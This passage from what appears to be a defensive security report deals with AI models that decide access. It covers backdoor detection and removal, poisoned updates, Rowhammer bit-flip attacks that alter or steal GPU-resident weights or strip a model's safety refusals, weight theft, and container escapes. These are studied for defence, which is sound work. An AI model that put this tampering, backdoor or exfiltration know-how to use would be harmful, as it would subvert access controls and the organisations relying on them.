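Once an organisation finds a trigger, it can retrain the model to ignore it. Zhang and colleagues used a language model to search for triggers in poisoned classifiers, added the likely ones to the training data with correct labels, and retrained. Attack success fell from an average of 93.3% to 14.3%, and clean accuracy fell from 91.9% to 88.6%. In the worst case, clean accuracy dropped to 70%. An access-control model on which one triggered request in seven still succeeded would be a poor defence, since the attacker could try several times.

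Li and colleagues instead located the neurons that a backdoor depended on and disabled them. They altered only 0.1% of the neurons, cut attack success by more than 95% relative to its starting level, and preserved about 97% of normal performance. But their method, too, starts by searching for the trigger. Reese and colleagues consider complete removal unsolved because the defender can't be certain that nothing remains.

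Model merging requires no search. The engineer averages the weights of two models fine-tuned from the same base, which can dilute a backdoor enough to stop it working. Tong and colleagues merged their scoring judge with another judge, and attack success fell from 93.8% to 0%, even though they had poisoned both models. The merged judge also agreed slightly more often with GPT-4o-mini, their measure of accuracy. With only 80 test questions, a true success rate of nearly 4% could still have produced no successes. They didn't test merging on the toxicity judge.

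Merging takes little computing power, so it is worth trying when an organisation has two suitable models. It probably won't help if the backdoor came with the base model, because both models would contain it. The merged model also makes different decisions from either original, so engineers need to test it like any new release.

### A second model

*SpecGuard* (2026) uses a second model to detect a backdoor while it is operating. Some systems speed up a large language model with a smaller "draft" model that guesses the next few tokens, which the large model then accepts or rejects. When a backdoor is triggered, the draft model predicts the large model's output less well, so the large model rejects more of the guesses. In its tests, at most 0.3% of triggered queries looked normal by this measure. Most false alarms came from short answers, which is a problem for a system that decides access,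 because its answer may be a single word.

It may be simpler to have two models judge each request and grant access only if both approve. The attacker then needs a trigger that works on both, which is a substantial barrier if they have different base models and training data. If both learned from the same scraped pages or the same rapid updates, one set of poisoned examples may have given them the same backdoor. The draft model has the same weakness, because if it has learned the attacker's response, its guesses will match and it won't trigger an alarm.

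A second model uses more computing power and refuses more harmless requests. If each model wrongly refuses 0.4% of them, as Claude Code's reviewer did, the pair could refuse up to 0.8%. Where the organisation can write fixed rules, a "rules AND model" design limits a backdoor with less computing power.

### Data records, delayed updates and rollback

The data for a gatekeeper is easier to control than the data for its base model. Reese and colleagues consider it impractical for any one organisation to fully vet the public datasets and models it relies on. But when a classifier is trained on a few thousand examples, engineers can record who supplied each one, who labelled it and when it arrived. They can then limit the number of examples from each source and remove any source that proves hostile. They can also hash a web document when they review it, then check later whether the page has changed.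 These records don't show whether an example is malicious, and keeping them takes staff time.

Rapid updating is useful because attackers share methods that work. Huang and colleagues note that Anthropic uses it in production so that its classifiers can learn from a few reported attacks to recognise many variations. Suppose attackers try a known method 100 times a day and the current model misses half the attempts. Delaying the update by a week for review would allow about 350 wrongful approvals. But an update installed without review could contain a backdoor that gives one attacker access for months.

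An organisation can avoid much of this delay by immediately blocking the reported attack with a temporary fixed rule while people check the new training examples. The rule will catch only close copies of the attack, but anyone can read it, and it can only refuse requests. The organisation can also run the updated model beside the old one for a week or two and refuse a request if either model refuses it. The update's new refusals then take effect immediately, and a poisoned update can't approve anything the old model would have blocked. An attacker could still get in by adding the trigger to the new attack, because the old model doesn't recognise that attack. A bad update could also refuse legitimate users during the trial.

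Reviewers can focus mainly on requests that the old model refused and the new one allows. They also need to trace machine-written training examples back to the original report, since one hostile report may have produced many. This review can find suspicious examples or unexpected approvals, but it is unlikely to reveal a well-chosen trigger. The organisation therefore needs to repeat the trigger search after each update, before it signs the new model.

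If an update turns out to be poisoned, the quickest remedy is to restore the model from before it. That reopens the weaknesses that later updates had closed, so the organisation may need temporary rules again until it has retrained the model without the bad examples. It can restore and retrain only if it has kept the old weights, the training data and a list of which examples went into each update. If the backdoor came with the base model, every saved version will contain it, and the organisation has to start again from a different base.

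## Changing the model in memory after it has been loaded

A signature check covers the model's file. Once the file passes, the inference server copies the weights into the memory of a GPU (graphics processing unit), the processor that does most of the model's arithmetic. Every later answer comes from that copy. If someone alters the copy, the file on disk still matches its signature, and the altered model may keep deciding access until the server next loads the file, which could be weeks later.

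An attacker who has taken over the inference server can overwrite the weights. But researchers have also used a separate program on the same GPU to alter a model, even though that program had no permission to access the model's memory.

### How Rowhammer works

GPU memory stores each bit as an electrical charge in a cell and arranges the cells in rows. To read a cell, the chip has to activate its whole row, and each activation makes the neighbouring rows leak a little charge. The chip regularly restores the charge in every row, at least every 32 milliseconds in GDDR6, the type of memory on many workstation GPUs. If a program activates a row often enough before then, a cell in a neighbouring row can lose so much charge that its bit flips. Researchers call this Rowhammer. In *GDDRHammer*, Hu, Brown and colleagues found that about 11,000 activations were typically enough on the Nvidia cards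 they studied.

The attacker never reads or writes the neighbouring row, so the rules that keep programs out of each other's memory don't prevent the attack. Memory makers have added a defence that detects rows with unusually many activations and recharges their neighbours early. It can track only a limited number of rows, so attackers also activate decoy rows so that it misses the rows used in the attack.

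### The arithmetic of one flip

The effect of a flip depends on which bit it hits. A 32-bit floating-point number has one sign bit s, eight exponent bits that form a whole number e, and 23 fraction bits that form a whole number f. For ordinary values, the number is

(−1)^s × (1 + f/2^23) × 2^(e − 127)

For 0.5, s and f are 0 and e is 126, or 01111110 in binary. Flipping the top exponent bit changes e to 11111110, or 254, and the number becomes 2^127, about 1.7 × 10^38. Flipping the lowest fraction bit adds only 2^−24, giving about 0.50000006.

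The same exponent flip has a different effect on 1.5. It changes the exponent from 127 (01111111) to 255 (11111111), which the format reserves for special values. Because the fraction of 1.5 isn't zero, the result is "not a number", and calculations that use it usually produce "not a number" too.

Language models normally run in shorter formats. BF16 keeps the eight exponent bits but has only seven fraction bits, while FP16 has five exponent bits and ten fraction bits.

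| Format | 0.5 after flipping the top exponent bit | 0.5 after flipping the lowest fraction bit |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | about 1.7 × 10^38 | about 0.50000006 |
| BF16 | about 1.7 × 10^38 | about 0.504 |
| FP16 | 32,768 | about 0.5005 |

INT8 stores each weight as a whole number from −128 to 127, which the software then scales. Flipping one bit can turn 5 into −123 but can't produce an enormous value, so INT8 models are usually harder to damage.

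Most weights in a neural network are between −2 and 2, and any floating-point weight in that range has a 0 in its top exponent bit. The most destructive flip is therefore from 0 to 1. On the card that Hu and colleagues examined most closely, 347 of 379 flips were from 0 to 1.

### Flips in real memory and flips chosen by software

*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) was the first attack to flip bits in the memory of a discrete graphics card. It produced eight flips across four memory banks of an Nvidia RTX A6000, a workstation card that cloud companies also rent out. In five image-recognition models running in FP16, flipping the top exponent bit of one weight cut accuracy by 56% to 80%, which left the models close to useless.

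The attacker in this experiment could run ordinary programs on the GPU but had no administrator rights. The attacker's data had to be in the same memory bank as the victim's, which can happen when a cloud company lets several customers take turns on one GPU. The GPU's memory error correction was turned off.

Attacks on language models have concentrated on finding the best bit to flip. Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025), in *SBFA*, give each weight a score:

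score = |gradient| × largest allowed change

The gradient measures how strongly the model's error responds to a small change in the weight. The allowed change is the largest that one bit flip can cause while keeping the weight within its layer's normal range, so a check for abnormally large weights would find nothing. The search skips weights that can't reach the top 100 scores, which reduced the work for Qwen3-14B from 14.8 billion calculations to 15,569. It then tests the 100 best candidates.

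Guo and colleagues tested seven Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 1.7 to 14 billion weights. With weights stored in BF16, flipping one bit cut every model's score to 0% on four-option exam questions, where guessing would score about 25%. One flip was also enough in 11 of 14 tests on INT8 weights. These are the best results from three runs, each scored on only 100 questions, but the drop is too large for that to matter much.

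A score of 0% suggests the model has stopped giving usable answers. If the software around a gatekeeper refuses access whenever it can't read the verdict, such a flip would lock everyone out, including the attacker.

An intruder would want a wrong answer to one particular request. *TFL* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2026) describes a way to find bit flips that produce a chosen false answer to a chosen question and leave other answers mostly unchanged. In the paper's example, the altered model names William Henry Harrison as the first US president but still answers other questions correctly. The paper reports success on Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama models with fewer than 50 flips. The tests covered general knowledge and arithmetic, not access decisions, but "allow" is a shorter answer than a president's name, so there is no obvious reason why a model that decides access would be harder to alter.

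Both searches require a full copy of the weights. An attacker has one if the organisation uses a published model unchanged, but would have to steal one if the organisation has fine-tuned it privately. Both also assume that Rowhammer can flip any bit the search selects, but only some memory cells are weak enough to flip. The most flips any attack has achieved so far on an A6000 is about 114,000 per gigabyte, or one bit in every 75,000. For Qwen3-14B, the *SBFA* search found 40 bits that could each ruin the exam score. If the weights land in memory at random, the chance that any of those 40 falls on a weak cell is about one in 1,900. An attacker can improve the odds by steering the victim's data towards weak cells, or by searching only among bits that can flip. Placing dozens of chosen bits on weak cells, as *TFL* may require, would still be much harder than placing one.

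Language models are still vulnerable. Guo and colleagues cite PrisonBreak, an earlier attack that removed a model's safety refusals with fewer than 25 bit flips. Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) note in *GPUBreach* that researchers had already used Rowhammer on a GPU for this kind of tampering.

### From one flip to the whole machine

Three attacks published in 2026, GDDRHammer, GeForge and GPUBreach, do not depend on flipping a bit in the right weight. They instead flip bits in the GPU's page tables, which keep programs apart by recording where each program's data is in physical memory. The GPU stores these tables in its own memory, where bits can flip. The attacker arranges memory so that an entry in one of their own tables falls on a weak cell, and the flip redirects that entry to another table. The attacker can then edit the second table like ordinary data and use it to read or write anything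 in the GPU's memory.

From then on, the number of flips hardly matters, because the attacker can change fifty weights or a million to any value and change them back afterwards. Lin and colleagues also used GPUBreach to read a language model's weights out of memory, which would give an attacker the copy of the model that the *SBFA* and *TFL* searches need.

The researchers also ruined models without changing their weights. PyTorch relies on cuBLAS, Nvidia's library for the matrix calculations in neural networks, and the library's code is in GPU memory while a model runs. It contained 5,436 branch instructions, which decide what the program does next. None of 1,000 attempts at changing branches at random worked. In less than two hours, a systematic search found one branch whose removal cut the accuracy of five image-recognition models from between 57% and 80% to about 0.1%, roughly the accuracy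 of guessing. The models ran at nearly the same speed and still gave answers in the proper form.

A hash of the weights would not have revealed the change, because the weights stayed the same. People would soon notice a gatekeeper giving random verdicts, so this change suits sabotage better than a quiet break-in. But an attacker with the same access could also alter the stored text of a request, or change the verdict before the server sends it.

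The attacks differ in how they get from the GPU to the rest of the computer. GDDRHammer and GeForge rely on the IOMMU (input–output memory management unit) being off. This hardware limits which parts of main memory a device such as a GPU can reach, and when it is off, a corrupted page table can point straight into main memory. According to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026), the IOMMU is off by default in BIOS settings, which control the hardware before the operating system starts.

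GPUBreach works even with the IOMMU on, because the GPU accesses only memory that the IOMMU allows it to use. Nvidia's driver, the privileged software that manages the card, exchanges messages with the GPU through this memory. The driver accepted a message length from the GPU without checking it, so a false length made the driver write past the end of its buffer. Lin and colleagues used this flaw to gain full administrator control of the computer. They assumed that the attacker could learn certain operating system memory addresses by other published methods.

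| Attack | Cards with real flips | Error correction | Control of the computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer (2025) | A6000 | Off | Not attempted |
| GDDRHammer (2026) | A6000 | Off | With the IOMMU off |
| GeForge (2026) | RTX 3060, A6000 | Off | With the IOMMU off |
| GPUBreach (2026) | A6000 | Off | With the IOMMU on |
| GPUThor (2026) | A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | On, for the A6000 | With the IOMMU on |

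All five start from a program running on the victim's GPU without special rights. An attacker who has already taken over the gatekeeper's inference server has easier ways to change the gatekeeper's answers, and would use Rowhammer mainly to reach signing keys or access rules that other accounts on the same machine protect. An outsider who rents time on a shared GPU may have no other way to reach the gatekeeper, and an organisation can block this route by giving the gatekeeper its own GPU.

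### Which cards are vulnerable

Hu and colleagues flipped bits on 16 of the 17 A6000 cards they tested, which belong to Nvidia's Ampere generation, but on none of the eight cards from the later Ada generation. The vulnerable cards ranged from 233 to 4,051 flips per gigabyte, so a test on one card is a poor guide to another of the same model. In *GeForge*, Wan, Guo and colleagues found over 1,100 flips on an RTX 3060, an ordinary desktop card.

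Large data-centre GPUs such as Nvidia's A100 and H100 use a different type of memory, HBM, in which the chips are stacked. None of these studies flipped a bit on a GPU with HBM. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, tried and failed to do so on an A30, which has HBM2. They also failed on several data-centre cards without HBM, including the A10, L4 and L40.

That is some reassurance, but HBM isn't immune. *GPUHammer* cites earlier research in which laboratory equipment flipped bits in HBM2 chips after about 20,000 activations. The attacks may have failed on the A30 only because its memory has a defence that these patterns don't defeat. Even the A6000 looked fairly resistant in 2025, when researchers had found only eight flips. In *GPUBreach*, Lin and colleagues interpret Nvidia's security notice as suggesting that Rowhammer may affect several generations, including Hopper, to which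 the H100 belongs.

GPUBreach's attack on the driver depends less on which card is used. Lin and colleagues saw no bit flips on an L4 or a laptop RTX 3080, so they simulated them, and the driver flaw still gave them control of the computer. If someone finds a way to flip bits on newer cards, the later steps of the attack may already work.

### Error-correcting memory

Nvidia's main advice against Rowhammer is to turn on error-correcting code (ECC) memory. On these workstation cards, ECC stores one extra byte for every 16 bytes of data, which lets the hardware correct one flipped bit, or detect but not correct two. Three flips can look like a single error in a fourth bit, in which case the hardware flips that bit too and the program continues with wrong data.

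ECC stopped the earlier attacks because they produced too few flips for two or three to fall within the same 16 bytes. GPUThor activates the rows next to its target much more often than it activates the decoy rows. With ECC off, it produced between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four types of card, and it took control of an A6000 in about a minute.

With ECC on, Lin and colleagues still found 94 double flips and one triple flip in four of the A6000's memory banks. They used the triple flip to get administrator control with the IOMMU also on. A double flip makes the card shut down every program, but the attacker can use the corrupted page table for about 10 milliseconds before that happens. That was long enough to take over the computer if the IOMMU was off.

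The result with both protections on depends on a single triple flip on one card, so it shows that the attack is possible but not how often it would work. Finding suitable flips took about four days, compared with less than a minute without ECC. I/O protection and ECC are therefore both worth having, though neither is a complete defence. The card also corrects and counts many single flips during those four days, so an administrator who watches the count may notice the attack. The count becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors, so a sudden rise is more informative than the total.

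ECC takes 6.25% of the card's memory, or 3 gigabytes on a 48-gigabyte A6000, and slows some work by up to 10%. It can also turn an attack on the model into an outage. GPUThor caused about one crash an hour on the A6000. If each crash takes 18 minutes to repair, the average that Lin and colleagues cite for cloud GPUs, the card is out of service for about five and a half hours a day. For a gatekeeper, an outage is usually better than a wrongful approval, provided that a second server can take over.

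Some organisations can't turn ECC on. The company that rented out the A4000, A4500 and A5000 for the GPUThor tests, for example, gave customers no way to do so. Stronger remedies would have to come from manufacturers. Memory makers could design chips that count the activations of every row, and Nvidia could make its driver check everything it receives from the GPU. The driver change would block GPUBreach's route to the rest of the computer and would need no new hardware.

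### Hashing and reloading the weights

An organisation can also check the weights while the model is running. The server hashes the weights when it loads them, then hashes them again at intervals and compares the results. A 14.8-billion-weight model in BF16 takes up about 30 gigabytes. A GPU that reads 700 gigabytes a second could read the whole model in about 0.04 seconds, so a check every minute would use less than 0.1% of the GPU's time, plus whatever the hash calculation adds. This estimate is based on typical speeds, not a measurement.

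Hashing the weights regularly should catch the flips in GPUHammer or *SBFA*, because a flipped weight stays flipped until something rewrites it. It is much weaker against an attacker who can write to GPU memory at will. They can alter the weights just after one check, get a request approved, and restore the weights before the next check. They could also change the hashing program, since its code is in the same memory. Hashing the weights on the computer's main processor avoids the second problem, but copying them there at 25 gigabytes a second takes more than a second each time, and the check fails if the attacker controls the whole computer.

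The check also needs to cover the library code, which GPUBreach altered. That is feasible because the code shouldn't change while the model runs. The check can't cover requests and half-finished calculations, because they change constantly and there is no approved hash to compare them with.

The server can also run test requests with known answers, which takes fewer resources. Every few minutes, it asks the gatekeeper to decide a few old cases, including some that should be allowed and some that should be refused. This would quickly reveal a model whose accuracy has collapsed, even if the weights are intact and the fault is in a damaged library. It probably wouldn't reveal a *TFL*-style change, which affects only the requests the attacker chose, for the same reason that accuracy tests miss a backdoor.

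If a check fails, the server can reload the weights from the signed file. Reading 30 gigabytes from a disk at 3 gigabytes a second takes about ten seconds, and another server can answer requests in the meantime. Some organisations may prefer to reload every night even if no check has failed, which limits how long an unnoticed bit flip can last.

Reloading the model restores its weights but doesn't fix the weak memory cells, so an attacker who has already found those cells can repeat the attack quickly. With ECC on, GPUThor's final stage took under two minutes to gain control of the A6000's memory. After an unexplained mismatch, it is therefore safer to move the gatekeeper to a different machine before reloading, and to keep the old machine for investigation.

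## Theft of the weights and what it gives an attacker

An attacker who can read a GPU's memory, as in the GPUBreach attack, can copy the gatekeeper model's weights and run the model on their own computer. The organisation's original keeps working normally, so the theft may go unnoticed.

The thief can then test the copy in private, where the organisation can't limit the rate of requests or block an account. Suppose a gatekeeper wrongly approves one in a million of the hostile requests an attacker might try. An attacker who sends the live system 1,000 requests a day would need nearly three years on average to find a mistake, and would leave about a million log entries. With a copy that answers 100 requests a second, the same search would take less than three hours on average, and the organisation would see only the one request that works. If the organisation trained the model on old access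 requests, the weights may also reveal parts of them.

The weights alone don't grant access, however, because they contain no signing key. The thief still has to get a request past the live system, including its fixed rules. Tests on the stolen copy may also mislead the thief if the live gatekeeper uses information that the copy lacks, such as each user's past behaviour.

### RAND's five security levels

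*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organisation RAND, introduced the usual scale for protecting weights. It draws on interviews with more than 30 experts and lists 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery. It defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attackers each should stop, and each level includes all the measures from the levels below.

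| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login; a log of access to the weights |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Encrypted weights that stay on servers; break-in tests by outsiders |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | A few central copies; narrow interfaces; approval by several people |
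| SL4 | Leading state hackers in their standard operations | Hardware limits on outgoing data; confidential computing, which runs the model in hardware-protected memory |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | A completely isolated network for weights not in production use; eight independent layers of security |

The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but were deeply divided about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

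RAND wrote the levels for the largest AI models and considered only theft. An organisation could therefore meet SL3 and still run a gatekeeper with a backdoor. SL2 is a reasonable minimum for a gatekeeper whose weights aren't public, but it doesn't cover insiders. An organisation that worries about its own staff needs at least some of the SL3 measures.

### Progress towards the higher levels

In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published a preliminary draft of its requirements, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They aim to make SL5 possible for AI companies by 2028 or 2029, and they assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. They would keep the weights in "weight enclaves", small isolated networks, each at a single site, that run only tested, signed code.

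Current chips don't meet the draft's requirements. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, depend on a protected area of the computer's main processor to isolate their memory, whereas Thiergart and colleagues want the AI chip to control this itself. They add that commercial designs aren't built to withstand physical attacks on the hardware. They also leave open whether private companies can vet their employees well enough without government help.

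*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked 53 specialists to rate areas of AI safety and security research. Access control, management of the keys that encrypt weights, and confidential computing all scored high for importance, but the specialists doubted that $10 million over two years would achieve much in any of them. The scores are a rough guide because some areas had only three ratings.

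Companies' published plans are also thin. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' plans for managing severe risks. The median score was 21% for the part that includes protection against theft. A company may protect its weights better than its score suggests, because that part also covers other safeguards and the researchers scored written commitments.

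A more specific proposal is the secure weight module, a device that would hold a model's weights and return only the model's answers. RAND had recommended developing something like this, similar to a hardware security module (HSM), which uses keys on request without releasing them. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) proposes building tamper-resistant modules of this kind. The experts consulted for the paper ranked them eighth in importance among possible projects and ranked confidential computing, which can protect many kinds of program, fourth. A secure weight module would do much less than confidential computing, so there would be less software and hardware to check.

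Sella Nevo and Dan Lahav worked on both the RAND report and *AI Security Priorities*, so the proposals aren't fully independent. A weight module is also harder to engineer than an HSM, because a signing key is tiny, whereas the module has to contain both the weights and the processors that run them. Gatekeepers might be a good first use, since a small one can fit on a single chip while the largest models need many.

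### Limits on outgoing data

A hardware limit on outgoing data slows a thief even if nobody detects the theft. A 16-gigabyte model contains 128 billion bits, so with a limit of 1 megabit (a million bits) a second, sending it out takes 128,000 seconds, or about 36 hours.

| Model | Size at two bytes per weight | Time to send at 1 megabit a second |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million weights | 200 MB | 27 minutes |
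| 8 billion weights | 16 GB | 36 hours |
| 1 trillion weights | 2 TB | 185 days |

The organisation has months to notice the theft of the trillion-weight model, but an attacker could take the 8-billion-weight model over a weekend. Many gatekeepers are that size or smaller, because they have to answer quickly and cheaply.

The attacker may not need to send the full file. Compressing the 8-billion-weight model to four bits per weight reduces the transfer time to about nine hours, and the compressed model, though not an exact copy, may be close enough for testing. If the organisation fine-tuned a published model, the attacker can already get the original and needs to steal only the changes. Some fine-tuning methods store these in a separate file, and a 50-megabyte file would take less than seven minutes to send.

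Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the limit works only if the model is much larger than the output it needs to send. A gatekeeper can sometimes meet this condition despite its small size, because its verdicts are short. Suppose it makes 100 decisions a second and each takes 100 bytes, including a request number and a code that proves where the answer came from. The organisation could then set the limit at 80,000 bits a second, and an attacker would need about 18 days to send out the 16-gigabyte model.

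If the gatekeeper also sends 200 words of reasoning with each verdict, it needs about 1 megabit a second, which brings the time needed to steal the weights back to about a day and a half. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing a model's written reasoning before the answer leaves the enclave. The organisation would then have to store the reasoning inside the enclave, and auditors would have to read it there.

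RAND's experts disagreed sharply about these limits. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. Which view is right for gatekeepers seems to depend mostly on how much the model has to write. The limits also don't protect a backup stored elsewhere or stop an employee from walking out with a disk.

### Copies on users' devices

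Weights are much harder to keep secret on a device the attacker owns. *Tessera* (2026) recovered all the weights of three small models from a Jetson AGX Xavier, an Nvidia computer for robots and other machines, without exploiting any software flaw. *Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels* (Barbaza, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues, 2025) showed that malicious circuitry in a wireless device could leak the device's model through its ordinary transmissions.

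*Tessera* proposes hardware that decrypts the weights only inside the AI chip, so an attacker who reads the main memory gets only encrypted data. It projects that memory would still run at 98.4% of its maximum speed. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests studying memory that erases itself when it detects tampering, but this still needs testing with AI hardware.

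Even if the weights were perfectly encrypted, the device's owner could still test the model. They could send it as many requests as they liked without the organisation's servers recording any of them. They couldn't inspect the weights, but this testing would give them most of what a thief would want from a stolen model that decides access.

Research on defences has concentrated on theft. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 works on models that run on users' devices. About half of the defences protected against theft of the model or similar intellectual property. Roughly a third of the attack papers concerned inputs designed to mislead the model, but none of the defence papers addressed such inputs.

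An organisation must therefore assume that attackers can study any gatekeeper it puts on users' devices. The device can screen out obvious problems, but a server should make the final decision with fixed rules or a different model. If the server uses the same model, anyone with the device can test attacks on it first. The developer of a malicious app can likewise test attacks on a phone's own permission checks by buying the same phone.

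### Should security depend on secret weights?

Cryptographers have held since the nineteenth century that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. They publish their algorithms so that others can look for flaws. Some people apply this principle to AI models, arguing that secrets leak anyway and that anyone can examine an open model.

By 2024 RAND knew of at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. One benefit of publishing a model is that an organisation can search it for backdoors itself.

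The comparison with ciphers is weaker than it looks, because a gatekeeper has no equivalent of a key. Knowing how a good cipher works gives an attacker almost no help without the key, which users can easily change. A gatekeeper's weights determine which requests it wrongly approves, so anyone who has them can look for those requests. Developers can usually fix a flaw in ordinary software by correcting a few lines of code, but fixing one in a neural network may require retraining, which can introduce new mistakes.

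The main argument for keeping the weights secret is that attackers then have to work on the live system, where each attempt takes time and leaves a log entry. An attacker can try to train an imitation from the live model's answers, but this usually takes many requests, which the organisation may notice. SL3 includes a limit on how many requests one set of credentials can make.

Weights are also easier to protect than many other secrets, because nobody can memorise 8 billion numbers and repeat them to someone else. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that technical know-how, by contrast, is spread across documents, code and people's memories, and that someone can reveal some of it in a brief conversation.

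Keeping the weights secret is worth some effort, but the system should remain reasonably safe if they leak. An organisation can test this by asking what would happen if someone published the weights tomorrow. If one mistake by the model could then make a stranger an administrator, the model has too much authority, and the organisation should reduce that authority even if the weights never leak.

If the gatekeeper is an openly published model, attackers may have a copy before the organisation installs it. RAND sees no value in guarding individual copies of such a model against theft. The organisation still has to stop anyone from altering its own copy, but it can put the money it saves on secrecy towards testing. It can search the model privately for mistakes, as an attacker would, preferably first. Popular models need more of this testing because attackers may be able to exploit a mistake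 found in one against every organisation that uses it.

Private fine-tuning makes the public copy less accurate for predicting what the live gatekeeper will do. This probably hinders an attacker only modestly, because the fine-tuned model is likely to share many of the original's mistakes. Fixed rules give stronger protection. A second gatekeeper with unpublished weights and a different base model also helps, because the attacker can't test a request against both in private.

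### Controlling who can copy the weights

Least privilege means giving each person and program only the access their work requires. Very few people need a gatekeeper's weights. For example, an engineer who adjusts the approval threshold needs only the model's scores on test requests, and an auditor needs only its decisions and the reasons for them.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's version of this principle, which is to limit the number of people who can access the weights without anyone else's approval. Developers would do their normal work through interfaces, which the company could then make more secure. This is far less ambitious than SL5, and a company with one small gatekeeper could do much of it now.

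The interface has to be narrow. RAND points out that even a function that returns a single weight would let a program copy the whole model by calling it for every weight. For everyday use, a gatekeeper's interface can be limited to accepting requests and returning verdicts. Researchers who investigate errors sometimes need more access, and they can work on an isolated machine under supervision.

The inference server has to read the weights to run the model, so an attacker who takes it over can usually copy them. Letting the server communicate only with the gateway makes it harder to get the copy out. Backups need the same protection as the original, because a thief will look for the least secure copy.

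Copying the weights to a new location should require approval from two people. Thiergart and colleagues would require at least one of the two to have the highest of five internal clearances, and they suggest cryptographic methods that prevent either person from acting alone. The two approvals have to be independent, unlike those for LiteLLM's October release. Joint approval could delay recovery if a server fails at night. The organisation can avoid this delay by letting approved servers reload an existing encrypted copy automatically, while still requiring two people to approve any export or copy to a new location.

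### Replacing a stolen model

An organisation can't revoke a stolen copy of the weights as it would a stolen key. It has to assume that the thief will eventually find requests that the model wrongly approves, so it needs a different model.

Until a replacement model is ready, the organisation can tighten the fixed rules, raise the approval threshold and send borderline requests to a person. Some of the requests that worked on the stolen copy will then fail on the live system. Legitimate users will also face more refusals and delays, so this is a poor long-term solution. Staff also need to review the access granted since the earliest likely date of the theft.

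Retraining the same base model on the same data is the quickest way to replace a stolen model, but the new model will probably repeat many of the old mistakes. A different base model is safer but requires more testing. Before the replacement goes into use, engineers can search the stolen model for requests that it wrongly approves, as the thief would, and check that the new one refuses them.

An organisation can prepare by keeping a tested reserve model built on a different base model. It should store the reserve separately, under different credentials, so that one break-in doesn't expose both, and retest it regularly as the access rules change. The expense is easiest to justify when the main model can grant access on its own. If strict rules already limit what the model can approve, the organisation can probably rely on those rules while it trains a replacement.

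## Isolating the machines that run the model

Replacing a stolen model achieves little if the thief still has a program running in the same cluster, the group of connected machines that runs the organisation's software. The program might have arrived in a malicious package or belong to another customer of the same cloud company. The harm it can do to the AI system that decides access depends on the boundaries between the two.

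| Boundary | What it separates | What both sides still share |
|---|---|---|
| Process | Each program's memory | The operating system, the GPU, and any files both accounts can open |
| Container | Files, running programs and network settings | The operating system's kernel and the GPU driver |
| Virtual machine | Whole operating systems | The hypervisor (the software that runs the virtual machines), the processor and the memory chips |
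| GPU partition | Parts of the GPU's memory and processing units | Some of the GPU's internal hardware, and often its driver |
| Physical machine | Processors and memory | The network, storage and administrators |
| Network | Machines that have no need to communicate | Switches, and whatever the permitted connections allow |

A program in the same container as the gatekeeper only has to cross the process boundary to reach it, while a program on another machine has to get through the network first.

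### Escaping from a container

Inference servers commonly run in containers. A container gives a program its own files and network settings, but the program still relies on the host machine's kernel, the core of its operating system. A program that needs a GPU also relies on the host's GPU driver. On Nvidia hardware, the Nvidia Container Toolkit connects the container to the driver by running small, highly privileged helper programs on the host as each container starts.

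Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes CVE-2025-23266, a flaw in one of these helpers. The helper inherited settings from the container's image, so whoever built the image could use a setting to make the helper load their own code. That code ran outside the container with full control of the host, where it could read or change the models and data of every other customer on the machine. A firewall does little to stop this attack, because the malicious code is already inside the image.

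The flaw affects the toolkit up to version 1.17.7, although versions before 1.17.5 are vulnerable only in CDI mode. Version 1.17.8 fixes it. For the GPU Operator, which installs the toolkit across a cluster, Nvidia lists versions up to 25.3.0 as affected and 25.3.1 as fixed, but Wiz lists 25.3.1 as affected too. Administrators can find out whether their machines are affected by checking which toolkit version each one runs. Those who can't upgrade can disable the faulty helper.

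Wiz reported the flaw on 17 May 2025 and Nvidia published its bulletin on 15 July. Three days later CISA recorded no known attacks, according to MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025). Wiz had found a similar escape in the toolkit in 2024, and another serious flaw, CVE-2026-24260, followed in July 2026. It let an attacker change something after the toolkit had checked it but before the toolkit used it. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* gives 1.19.1 as the fixed version and offers no workaround. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) also lists GPU Operator versions up to 26.3.1 as affected, so an organisation that stopped upgrading after the 2025 fix is vulnerable again.

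Hosted AI services are the most exposed because they let customers upload their own containers, and an attacker can open an account. Wiz reports that similar escapes gave its researchers access to sensitive customer data at Replicate and DigitalOcean, two companies that run AI models for customers. These were demonstrations, but a criminal could have started with the same access.

Wiz concludes that containers shouldn't be all that separates customers and recommends adding at least one stronger barrier, such as a virtual machine. An attacker who escapes from the container then controls only that virtual machine's operating system, and needs a second flaw, in the hypervisor, to reach other customers. Each customer's virtual machine runs an extra operating system, which takes up memory and needs its own updates.

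### Data left in memory

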